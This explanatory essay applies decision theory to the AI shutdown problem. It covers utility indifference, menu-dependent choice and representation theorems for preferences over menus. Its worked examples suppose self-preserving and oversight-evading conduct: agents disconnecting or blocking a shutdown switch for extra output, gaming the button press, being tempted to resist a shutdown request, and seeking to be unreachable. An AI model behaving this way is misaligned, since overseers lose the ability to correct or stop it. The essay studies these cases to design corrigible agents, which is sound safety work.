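# Can agents that value keeping shutdown options be modelled as utility maximisers over outcomes?

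## What it means to value keeping a shutdown option

The shutdown problem is the problem of building artificial agents that do useful work and do not resist when people switch them off. It is a problem in AI safety, but most of the tools for studying it come from decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and values. The problem arises because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by staying on. Even a goal with no reference to the off-switch can therefore give the agent a reason to disable it.

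One possible remedy is an agent that cares about its shutdown switch as well as its task, and keeps the switch working even when nobody is going to press it. It is unclear whether the ordinary theory of rational choice can describe such an agent. In that theory, an agent acts as if it assigned numbers to outcomes and maximised them. A switch that nobody presses seems to change nothing about the outcome, so it is hard to see how the theory could assign a value to keeping it working.

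### Preferences, utilities and menus

An outcome is a complete description of what results from a choice, at whatever level of detail the theory allows. Much of the argument about shutdown depends on that level of detail. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of rain or sun on a holiday. A menu, which economists also call an opportunity set, is the set of options from which someone will later choose. The overseer of a machine with a working off-switch has a menu of two options, to let the machine run or to stop it. If the switch is disconnected, the overseer can only let the machine run.

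The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two uses of the word "preference". Many economists take a preference to be only a pattern of choice, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the pattern. The economists' use is convenient for machines because it makes no assumptions about what goes on inside them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) illustrates this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which acts as if it knew that rooks are worth more than knights, whether or not it does. In this sense, a robot prefers X to Y if it reliably takes X when both are on offer.

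A utility representation assigns a number to each option so that the agent always chooses as if it were maximising that number. A pattern of choice has such a representation only if it meets certain conditions.

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The encyclopedia's doubtful example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where a thoughtful person may have no ranking at all.
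- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. Someone who breaks this by going round in a circle will pay a little to swap C for A, then accept B for A and C for B, and end up where they started with less money.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which is better. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, you also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

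If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign higher numbers to the options it prefers. To get numbers whose averages also rank gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two conditions, independence and continuity. Continuity means that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome never rules out a gamble. For example, people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note despite a tiny risk of being killed. An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

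The best-known violation of independence is related to unused options. Maurice Allais noticed in the 1950s that many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. People usually justify it by saying that it would be awful to end up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. On this view, the option they turned down makes the result worse.

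A further condition is that the ranking of X and Y stays the same whatever other options are available. Thornley calls this Option Set Independence, and it usually goes unstated because it seems obvious. A diner violates it by choosing soup over salad when those are the only dishes on the menu, but salad over soup when the menu also lists fish. Such menu-dependent choice differs from a preference over menus, which ranks whole menus before anyone has chosen from them, as when the same diner picks a restaurant because its menu is longer.

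### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

What exactly should an agent with an off-switch do? Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the broader of the two standard answers. Their word for an agent that accepts correction is "corrigible", and they set at least four requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
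2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, also when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Keeping a shutdown option is an attractive goal to give an agent because nobody has to write down all of human values first. Nayebi (2026), who restates the idea for a recent workshop, describes it as a more neutral target than human values because people can still fix the system, whatever else is wrong with it.

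Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is less demanding. It is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, similarly defines the problem as building useful agents that do not resist shutdown, and cites both sources for this definition.

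The short list requires less than the long one. Suppose the wire behind the button has come loose and only the robot has noticed. A corrigible robot fixes the wire or tells someone. A robot that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button gains nothing from the repair, and it can leave the wire loose and still satisfy all three of Thornley's clauses as long as nobody presses the dead button. Read very strictly, the second clause even counts against the repair, because the repair makes an effective press possible, but Thornley does not intend that reading. He starts with a working button that people control, asks for an agent that will leave it that way, and notes that corrigibility also requires repair. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, likewise sets aside repair and preservation. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he does not assume that it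 is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

The two lists concern different facts. Thornley's second clause is about the agent not influencing the probability of an event, the pressing of the button. The duty to repair is about a conditional, that the agent would stop if someone pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the agent can change whether the conditional is true without changing any event.

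Soares and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to write a utility function that would make an agent shut down on command, give it no motive to prevent or cause the command, have it build only successors that also obey, and otherwise leave it to pursue its ordinary goal. A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a one-half chance that the shutdown button is pressed. If shutdown is worth 3, the agent expects 6.5, so it will give up a unit of output to block the button and get 9. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 and would do better by making sure the button is pressed. It might then misbehave on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

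Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the reward for each action. N(a) is the task utility that the agent expects from action a if nobody presses the shutdown button, and S(a) is the shutdown utility that it expects if someone does. (Shutdown utility is high when the whole system stops cleanly and low when parts of it carry on.) If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction of N(a) − S(a). Its expected utility after a press is then S(a) + N(a) − S(a) = N(a), the same as without a press. Because the agent's expected utility doesn't depend on the probability of a press, it has no reason to sacrifice utility to change that probability.

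S(a) drops out too. The agent prefers an action that raises N even slightly to one that keeps its ability to shut down, however much that ability adds to S. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that brings the machines to a safe halt when someone presses the button takes slightly more effort to write, so the agent won't write it. The method also doesn't make the agent fully indifferent, despite its name. The agent chooses as if it were sure that nobody will press the button. If a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, the agent will build an arm that presses the button on tails, because if there is no press, the coin must have landed heads, which raises the plan's expected utility from 5 to 10.

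The paper suggests that a different way of calculating conditional expectations may fix the second defect. The first looks deeper, since it comes directly from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. It leaves open how much an agent should give up to keep its shutdown behaviour intact, a question Soares and colleagues raise but do not answer. An indifferent agent would give up nothing. They point out that an agent willing to give up everything would waste resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. A sensible amount lies somewhere in between, and an agent willing to give up that much must in some sense value the shutdown option.

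### Two cases

There are very different reasons for paying, though, and two small cases keep them apart.

In Case A, a robot can run a task that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and stopping is worth 0. Without an off-switch, the robot runs the task, because the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a person who can tell the good task from the bad one has a working off-switch, they stop only the bad one, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that cares only about output should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 units to keep that switch connected. This figure depends on the person's judgement. If they decided by coin toss whether to press it, the expected value would be 1, and the robot would do better without the switch. The off-switch game, a formal model of this situation, gives the conditions under which the robot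 does better by deferring to the person.

In Case B the robot knows that the task is good and that nobody will press the button. It can produce 10 with the switch disconnected or 9 with it connected, perhaps because the switch draws a little power. The choice affects nothing else.

A robot that takes 9 in Case B gives up a unit of output for a switch that will stay unused. This choice alone is compatible with maximising a utility function over output, because a robot that preferred less output would also take 9. Now suppose the same robot also chooses between 10 and 9 with the switch connected either way. If it is good at its job, it prefers 10. Let u be any function that assigns a utility to each level of output. The choice in Case B requires u(9) to be at least as great as u(10), and the second choice requires u(10) to be greater than u(9), so no function fits both choices. This holds whatever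 the shape of u, and caution cannot explain the choice of 9 either, because Case B involves no risk.

Case B has to make the robot artificially certain that its task is good, to rule out the possibility that it keeps the switch as insurance against a bad task. Suppose instead that the task has some probability q of being bad, worth −10 as before, and that an alert person would then press the switch if it were connected. Disconnecting has an expected value of 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q, while staying connected has an expected value of 9(1 − q), or 9 − 9q. Staying connected is better when q exceeds 1/11, about 9%. A robot with that much doubt about its task would therefore keep the switch connected even if it cared only about output, provided it trusted its overseer to press the switch when the task was bad.

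### Three readings of the choice

One can still insist that the option is valuable only because it is useful. On this reading, a working switch is worth what people will do with it, which is 4 in Case A and 0 in Case B, and a robot that gives something up to keep the switch in Case B does not fully believe the stipulation. This reply is reasonable, because real agents are never certain. If it is right, the amount the robot will give up should shrink towards zero as its doubts do, which one could check. If the robot will still give up 1 however sure it becomes, usefulness is not the explanation.

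Another reading makes the option part of the outcome. On this reading, "nine units" and "ten units" are incomplete descriptions. The robot was choosing between nine units with people able to stop it and ten units with people unable to. These are refined outcomes, meaning that their descriptions include the available options. A simple utility function over them counts the units of output and adds 2 if the switch is connected. In Case B, keeping the switch connected scores 11 and disconnecting it scores 10, while in the second choice the higher output scores 12 and the lower scores 11. Every condition of expected utility still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in this way, arguing that if the context of a choice affects how the agent sees an option, the option's description should reflect that. The framework in Thornley's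 paper also allows this. His agents have preferences over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, so a trajectory already includes the act of cutting the wire. He describes an agent that dislikes such acts as having "terminal reasons" to leave the button alone.

The move may be too easy. If the description of an outcome can include anything, some utility function will fit any behaviour, so calling the robot a utility maximiser no longer rules anything out. There is also a practical worry. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for blocking the button because an agent with a motive to block it will search for methods that the definition of "blocking" misses. That objection concerns how to build an agent, not whether a utility function can describe a finished agent's choices. The two questions are easy to confuse, but showing that such a description exists is much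 less valuable than showing how to build the agent.

Or the robot may value the option *apart from outcomes*. It then ranks the menus it could leave to its overseer, and puts the menu with "run" and "stop" above the menu with only "run", even though "run" will happen in either case. It may still be possible to assign numbers to the menus, but the numbers would belong to sets of options and need not follow from the value of the outcomes. Soares and colleagues wondered whether a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but didn't say what would replace it. A ranking of menus is one candidate.

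Case B distinguishes the first reading from the other two, but not those two from each other. A robot that finds the switch merely useful takes 10, while a robot that counts the switch as part of the outcome and a robot that ranks menus both take 9.

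## Choosing from a menu and ranking menus

Ranking the menus a robot leaves to its overseer is different from making choices that depend on the menu the robot itself faces. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent can do either without the other. Keeping a shutdown option open requires a robot to rank menus, but its own choices need not be menu-dependent.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

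The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of menu-dependent choice in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

Her choices break the contraction condition, also known as Chernoff's condition or Sen's property α. The condition requires an agent who chooses x from a menu to still choose x when we remove some of the other options. The guest takes an apple when there are two, but leaves that same apple if it is the only one.

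No fixed utility function over "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. Her choice from the one-apple basket requires u(nothing) > u(apple), and her choice from the two-apple basket requires u(apple) > u(nothing). Giving the second apple a separate utility doesn't help, because that number appears in neither inequality. *Choosing and Describing* (Neumann, 2007) critically examines another of Sen's examples, which has the same structure. Someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake picks the small piece over the medium one, but picks the medium one when a large piece is added.

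Some apparent violations occur because the menu changes the agent's beliefs. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a restaurant customer orders fish when the menu lists steak and fish. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He believes that only good restaurants serve such things, and that only good restaurants can cook steak well. Suppose a good steak has a utility of 10 for him, a bad steak 0 and the fish 6. If he thinks there is an even chance that the kitchen is good, the steak has an expected utility of 5, so he orders fish. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 90%, the same utilities give the steak an expected utility of 9, so he orders steak.

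Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, call this menu-dependent information and distinguish it from menu-dependent criteria. The difference is whether one can state what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. This is possible for the quality of a steak but not for "not the last apple", since whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. Only menu-dependent criteria are a real difficulty for a utility function over the items, because the ordinary theory already allows beliefs to change.

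### Ranking menus in advance

*A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) illustrates preferences over menus with a shopper who wants one particular camera and considers every shop that stocks it equally good. It contrasts Alice, who can predict her own choice and so cares only about the best item on a menu, with Bob, who isn't sure which of two items he will prefer and so wants both available.

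Suppose these two are going to a party where the fruit basket will hold either one apple or one apple and one pear. A third guest, Carol, isn't hungry and just wants to be polite. To her, this means accepting an apple if there is other fruit, but leaving it if it's the last piece. She can be polite with either basket.

| Guest | Takes from the apple basket | Takes from the apple-and-pear basket | Basket they would ask for beforehand |
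|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Apple | Apple | Either |
| Bob | Apple | Whichever fruit he wants by then | Apple and pear |
| Carol | Nothing | Apple | Either |

Bob prefers some menus to others, but his choices are not menu-dependent. He knows which fruit he wants by the time he chooses, and if he takes the apple when a pear is also available, he would take it when it is the only option. Carol's choices are menu-dependent, but she has no preference between the menus.

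The two can also occur together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take an example from Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu in which a man reads the official government newspaper as long as several others are available. When the government bans every paper except the official one and a fairly pro-government one, he stops reading newspapers in protest. He probably also preferred the fuller newsstand, although he only ever bought the official paper there.

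The robot that keeps its switch connected in Case B resembles Bob more than Carol, but it differs from Bob in two ways. Bob wants the pear available because he may eat it, while the robot is certain that nobody will use the switch. Bob also ranks menus for himself, while the robot ranks them for its overseer.

The robot's own choices can satisfy the contraction condition, because it can keep ranking the connected switch above the extra unit whatever third option is available. So it can satisfy the menu-independence premise of Thornley's shutdown theorem. Thorstad also leaves that premise unchallenged, though he notes that Sen disputes it.

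### Stopping when asked

A corrigible agent carries on when nobody objects and stops when someone asks it to. It therefore chooses "run" over "stop" on one occasion and "stop" over "run" on another. Both options are available each time, so the choice changes with the situation and not with the menu, although it can look like menu dependence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a consumer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and soup over salad in cold weather. The weather explains this switch without any change in the dishes available.

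Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but prefers not eating it if told to drop it. A utility function can represent such a conditional preference if the outcomes record whether there was a request. For a robot that nobody has asked to stop, running might be worth 10 and stopping 0. After a request, running might be worth −10 and stopping 5. The robot then maximises utility by running when there is no request and stopping when there is one.

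Thorstad describes two ways a shutdown request can change an agent's behaviour. It may change the agent's beliefs, because a person who asks for a shutdown has probably seen something dangerous. Or the agent may care about respecting people's wishes, so that ignoring a request makes the history worse in itself. The restaurant customer and the polite guest differ in much the same way, but a request leaves the menu unchanged.

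An agent that prefers to stop when asked may still try to avoid being asked. With the numbers above, the robot gets 10 if nobody speaks and at most 5 if someone does, so it would prefer that nobody spoke. The agent's reason for obeying also matters. An agent that stops because the request is evidence of danger has some reason to want to hear it, but one that just dislikes disobeying may do best where no one can reach it.

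### A robot that depends on the menu

A robot with two work plans gives a shutdown case that really is menu-dependent. The careful plan pauses every hour for inspection and produces 8 units. The brisk plan pauses once a day and produces 10 units. The off-switch works throughout both plans. When offered only these two, the robot picks the careful plan.

Now a technician leaves a cabinet open, so the robot has a third option, disconnecting the switch and producing 12 units. The robot leaves the switch alone but picks the brisk plan. Its rule is to produce as much as it can without taking the option that leaves people with the least control. When it had only two plans to choose from, this rule excluded the brisk one. Now disconnecting the switch would leave people with the least control, so the rule allows the brisk plan. The robot breaks the contraction condition in the same way as the cake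 eater.

If the robot could learn something about the plans from the open cabinet, the case would be like the steak example. So suppose everybody knows the cabinet is open, the technician will close it as soon as the robot has chosen a plan, and the robot learns nothing new about either plan from its being open.

A corrigible agent should not behave like this. The brisk plan is equally easy for people to stop in both situations, so if hourly inspections were worth 2 units of output before the technician opened the cabinet, they still are afterwards. The rule also makes the robot easy to exploit, because anyone can get it to accept fewer inspections by giving it the opportunity to do something worse.

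The opposite reversal is more appealing. A robot might pick the brisk plan at first, then submit to hourly inspections once it could disconnect the switch. In practice, there are good reasons to do this. The open cabinet might be a sign that someone has tampered with the switch, or it might stay open all day, in which case the brisk plan would leave the switch exposed and unwatched for long periods. But the first reason depends on new information, and the second changes what the brisk plan involves. The stipulations exclude both. Without those reasons, the robot gives up 2 units to show restraint, and people are no better able to stop it than before. This is harmless, but it isn't needed to meet any of the four requirements of Soares and colleagues.

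Their duty to repair doesn't require menu-dependent choice either. Suppose a robot mends a broken switch when it can, and otherwise carries on working with the switch broken. Mending, which it chooses from the larger menu, isn't on the smaller one, so its choices don't violate the contraction condition.

It would be simpler for the robot to cross out "disconnect the switch" wherever it appears and choose among the remaining options as usual. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) represent a norm like this as a set of forbidden pairs, each containing a menu and an item the agent may not choose from it. The agent then chooses the best permitted item. For Sen's guest, the apple is forbidden when the basket holds one apple, but nothing is forbidden when it holds two. For the robot, disconnecting is forbidden on every menu that includes it. Because the same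 item is forbidden everywhere, the robot's choices among the others still obey the contraction condition.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people rarely treat norms as absolute. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. A robot could likewise weigh its switch against output. If a connected switch is worth 3 extra units, the brisk plan scores 13 and disconnecting scores 12, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It would disconnect if doing so scored 14. Its ranking never depends on the menu, but its safety depends on how much it can gain by disconnecting. A robot can therefore satisfy either menu-independence or corrigibility without satisfying the other.

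### Were the options described too coarsely?

Sen argued more generally that the idea of internal consistency of choice is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The guest's behaviour looks erratic if we see only choices between apples and nothing, but sensible once we know that she cares about manners.

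The usual reply, which Neumann makes, is that Sen's examples leave out features that are crucial to the choice. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different acts, so we can give them different utilities: 0 for the last apple, 1 for nothing and 2 for an apple when another remains. The guest then maximises utility with either basket.

Bossert and Suzumura make a related point about another of Sen's cases, in which someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home when the host also offers cocaine. They suggest that the person's preferences may not be about the items on the menu. "Tea" could mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in a house that is presumably free of it, and the offer of cocaine rules out the second. If the guest prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine,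 the choices are not odd.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if every option's description includes the entire menu, no option appears on two menus, so no choices can violate the contraction condition. To avoid this, they propose recording only the differences that matter to the agent. For Sen's guest, the last apple among ten pears is the same option as the last apple among five, so taking it in one case but not the other would still be inconsistent.

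This is a good answer to the earlier worry that redescription rules nothing out, but accepting it means accepting much of Sen's argument, because an observer must already know what the agent cares about to decide which differences matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this and conclude that their method reinforces Sen's point. They add that a violation shows only that either the agent is inconsistent or the observer has described its options wrongly.

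An engineer who sees the robot switch from the careful plan to the brisk one can't tell from those two choices alone whether it is malfunctioning or following a rule. Testing more menus in simulation would help. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth option that leaves people with even less control, such as disconnecting the switch and locking everyone out of the building. If the robot is following its rule, disconnecting the switch alone is now acceptable, and the robot will do it because it produces 12 units. A utility function can describe this behaviour if the outcomes record whether the robot passed up something worse.

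## Representation theorems for preferences over menus

A utility function over items already implies a ranking of menus for someone like Alice at the party, who can predict her own choice. The value of a menu A is the utility of the best item on it:

V(A) = max u(x), over all items x in A.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique call such agents "strategically rational", a term they take from David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979).

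A representation theorem identifies the rankings that fit a given formula. Here, the formula values a menu by its best item. If the number of items is finite, a ranking of menus fits this formula when it is complete and transitive and meets one further condition: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A is exactly as good as A and B combined. These conditions are enough because we can build any menu one item at a time, starting with the best. Each new item is no better on its own than the menu so far, so adding it doesn't change the menu's value. The whole menu is therefore as good as its best item alone, and we only need to assign numbers to single items.

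Suppose a robot ranks the menus it could leave to its overseer, placing {run, stop} above {run} and {run} above {stop}. This ranking violates the condition, which requires {run} to be as good as {run, stop} because {run} is better than {stop}. No utilities for running and stopping can produce the ranking, because the menu with both would have to be worth more than either item on it.

This doesn't yet show that the robot cares about anything besides outcomes, since the robot in Case A has the same ranking and cares only about output. The formula fails in Case A because the value of "run" depends on whether the task is good, which the overseer learns before choosing.

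### Preference for flexibility

Kreps found a formula that covers this case. His theorem replaces the condition above with two weaker ones, so it assumes three things about a ranking of menus:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding the items in B to menu A makes no difference, then adding them to a larger menu that contains A makes no difference either.

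An agent has a preference for flexibility if it satisfies the second condition and sometimes ranks the larger menu strictly higher. The third condition is reasonable because the agent will eventually take only one item. A torch needs batteries to work, but someone who can take only one of the two will get no light either way. So if adding a torch doesn't improve a menu, it still won't when batteries are on the menu too.

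A ranking of menus over a finite set of items meets these conditions exactly when we can represent it by

V(A) = the sum, over all states s, of max U(x, s), over all items x in A.

A state is one way things may turn out before the later choice, and U(x, s) is the value of item x in state s. The agent behaves as if it will learn the state and then take the best item in that state, and as if it values a menu by adding up the values of these best items over all the states.

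Case A has two states, one for each kind of task. Running is worth 10 in the good state, which has probability 0.6, so it contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6. It is worth −10 in the bad state, which has probability 0.4, so it contributes 0.4 × −10 = −4. Stopping contributes 0 in both.

| Menu | Good task | Bad task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {run, stop} | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {run} | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| {stop} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

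The switch's whole value of 4 comes from the bad state, where stopping raises the total from −4 to 0.

In Case A we knew the states in advance, but the theorem also holds when we know only the ranking. One proof uses closure operators, which Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique study. We start with any menu and add every item that would not change its value if added alone. By the third condition, adding all of these items together doesn't change its value either. The resulting menu is *full*, meaning that any further item would improve it.

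The construction has one state for each full menu F. In that state, every option on F is worth 0 and every other option is worth a positive number w(F). A menu is therefore worth w(F) in that state if it contains an option that is not on F, and 0 otherwise.

We now choose the numbers so that worse menus have a greater total loss. We start with the best full menus and work down. When we reach F, we have already chosen the numbers for all the larger full menus that contain F, because they are better than F. We can therefore choose w(F) to bring F's total loss to any sufficiently high level. We give full menus of equal rank the same total loss, and make it greater than the loss for any full menu ranked above them. Every other menu has the same total loss as the full menu we get by adding the items that make no difference to it, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking.

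For the robot, {run}, {stop} and {run, stop} are all full. In the state for {run}, stopping is worth, say, 1 and running is worth 0. In the state for {stop}, running is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. In the state for {run, stop}, everything is worth 0, so we can ignore it. The scores are 3 for {run, stop}, 2 for {run} and 1 for {stop}. This is the right order, although the numbers differ from those in Case A.

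### States that nobody observes

The robot's ranking of {run, stop} above {run} is the proof's only basis for creating a state in which stopping is better than running. If the robot in Case B ranks the three menus in the same order, it also meets all of Kreps's conditions. The formula then represents it as if there were a state in which the overseer should stop it, even though the robot is certain that its task is good.

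We therefore can't use Kreps's formula to tell whether a robot keeps the switch because it might be useful or because it values the option apart from outcomes, since either kind of robot fits the formula. The states are part of our description of the ranking, and a robot's doubts about its task are only one possible source of them.

Later choices provide more evidence. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine an agent's ranking of menus with its choices from them. If the same states explain both, the agent has correctly anticipated its choices, and the two kinds of evidence together determine how probable each state is. In Case A, an observer would see the overseer stop the robot about 40% of the time, as the robot expects. In Case B, the robot's ranking would suggest a state in which the overseer stops it, but the overseer would never do so. This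 test needs a long record, though, because an option kept as insurance against a rare disaster may also go unused for years.

There is a further problem with inferring states from a ranking, which is that very different sets of states can fit it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with an agent that has three items and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. (Simple measures of freedom count options in the same way.) We can call the items run, slow and stop. Here are two sets of states that fit this ranking, with each item's value in the three states of each set:

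| Item | First set of states | Second set of states |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Slow | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Stop | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In the first set of states, menus of one, two and three items are worth 4, 5 and 6. In the second they are worth 3, 5 and 6, so the ranking is the same. But the agent's later preferences differ, because it is indifferent between two of the items in every state of the first set and never indifferent between any two in the second.

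Dekel and colleagues' solution is to put lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers "run" and a coin toss between "slow" and "stop", and we add a coin toss between "run" and "slow". With the first set of states, the menu is still worth 5, because in every state one of the original entries is at least as good as the new one. With the second set, the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new coin toss is worth 1.5 in the middle state, where the original entries are worth 1 each. An agent that prefers the longer menu therefore doesn't fit the first set.

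They show that this works in general. If the agent's preferences in each state satisfy expected utility, and there are finitely many states, its ranking of menus of lotteries determines the states uniquely. The conditions for such a representation to exist are weak. Apart from completeness, transitivity, continuity and not being indifferent between all menus, the agent only has to be indifferent to gaining the ability to randomise among the items it already has. To represent the ranking by a sum over states, they also require the independence condition for menus. (If there are infinitely many states, the sum requires a stronger form of continuity, which a correction to the paper discusses.)

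Lotteries also make the size of the numbers meaningful. We gave {run, stop}, {run} and {stop} the values 6, 2 and 0 in Case A, and 3, 2 and 1 in the proof. Suppose a robot can choose between {run} for certain and a gamble that gives {run, stop} with probability 1/3 and {stop} otherwise. The gamble is worth 2 under the first set of values, so the robot is indifferent, but about 1.7 under the second, so the robot prefers {run}. Two robots that rank the three basic menus the same way can therefore differ in how much they value a working switch, and we can measure the difference.

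Even so, preferences over menus don't reveal the probabilities of the states. Running contributes 6 in the good state of Case A, but this could be a 60% chance of 10 or a 30% chance of 20. Dekel and colleagues suggest finding something with the same value in every state. A person booking a restaurant months ahead may not know what food they will want, but they may know what money will be worth to them. If so, we can measure the values in each state against money and work out the probabilities. Electricity might do the same for a robot, if a unit of it is worth as much during a bad task as during a good one.

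Dekel and colleagues are mainly motivated by the possibility that an agent knows its list of possible problems is incomplete, which the two-state description of Case A leaves out. A robot like this could want its overseer to have an off-switch without being able to describe any situation in which the overseer should use it. Its ranking would still imply a state in which stopping is better. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such an agent foresees the states in its representation or only acts as if it did.

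### Preference for commitment

Kreps's second condition rules out wanting fewer options, but people often want fewer. They keep cigarettes out of the house or lock away savings until they retire. An agent has a preference for commitment if it prefers some menu to a larger one that contains it. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting some states count negatively. In such a state the agent will choose what it then wants most, but in advance it would rather not be able to.

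Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer a more specific model. Their example is someone who plans in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. They might go to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the temptation. At a restaurant that serves both, they might still order the vegetarian meal, but resisting the hamburger would be unpleasant. So they rank the vegetarian menu first, the menu with both second, and the menu with only the hamburger last.

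Gul and Pesendorfer assume completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and add a condition called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined must be no better than A and no worse than B. They reason that an item the agent doesn't choose can tempt it but can't benefit it, and that only the most tempting item matters. Suppose the agent would choose something in A from the combined menu, while the strongest temptation is in B. Then A alone is at least as good as the combined menu, because the agent could make the same choice with no more temptation. B alone is no better than the combined menu, which has the same strongest temptation and includes everything in B.

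Rankings that satisfy these conditions are the ones that fit the formula

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with both maxima over the items in A.

Here u measures how good an item is when it's the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the item with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the chosen item.

For example, a robot that someone has asked to shut down might have a menu of two options. Complying has u = 5 and v = 0, while resisting has u = 0 and v = 3.

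- With only "comply" on the menu, the value is 5 + 0 − 0 = 5.
- With "comply" and "resist", complying scores 5 on u + v and resisting scores 3, so the robot complies. The value is 5 − 3 = 2.
- With only "resist", the value is 3 − 3 = 0.

The robot shuts down whenever it can, but it would give up to 3 units to lose the option of resisting. The drop from 5 to 2 also shows how we can infer temptation from a ranking of menus, without examining the robot's internals. If resisting were more tempting, with v = 6, the robot would resist whenever it could. The menu with both options would then be worth max(5, 6) − 6 = 0, the same as the menu with only resisting.

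Gul and Pesendorfer also consider agents with no self-control. Such an agent always takes the most tempting item or, if several tie, the one among them with the highest u. When it ranks menus in advance, it values each menu at the u of the item it will take.

Set betweenness is a strong assumption, because temptations can vary. Suppose our robot can resist by cutting a wire or locking a door, and is equally likely to be tempted by either, but never by both at once. Let v = 3 for the option that tempts it and v = 0 for the other. A menu of "comply" and "cut the wire" is worth 2 half the time and 5 the rest, which averages 3.5, and so is a menu of "comply" and "lock the door". With all three options, the robot is always tempted by one of them, so the menu is worth only 2. This violates set betweenness, because the combined menu is worse than either of the smaller ones. Dekel and colleagues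 gave a similar example with sweet and salty snacks, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) later argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

An agent can also want fewer options without feeling tempted by any of them. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a physician who expects people to judge her decisions in hindsight. The guidelines list two treatments, and she could also make an experimental one available. This would raise the expected benefit to her patient from 6 to 6.5. But it would also raise the expected benefit she could have achieved with perfect foresight from 8 to 10, so her expected shortfall would grow from 2 to 3.5. If she suffers a cost K for each unit of shortfall, the guideline menu is worth 6 − 2K and the longer one is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. She therefore prefers the guideline menu if K is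 greater than 1/3.

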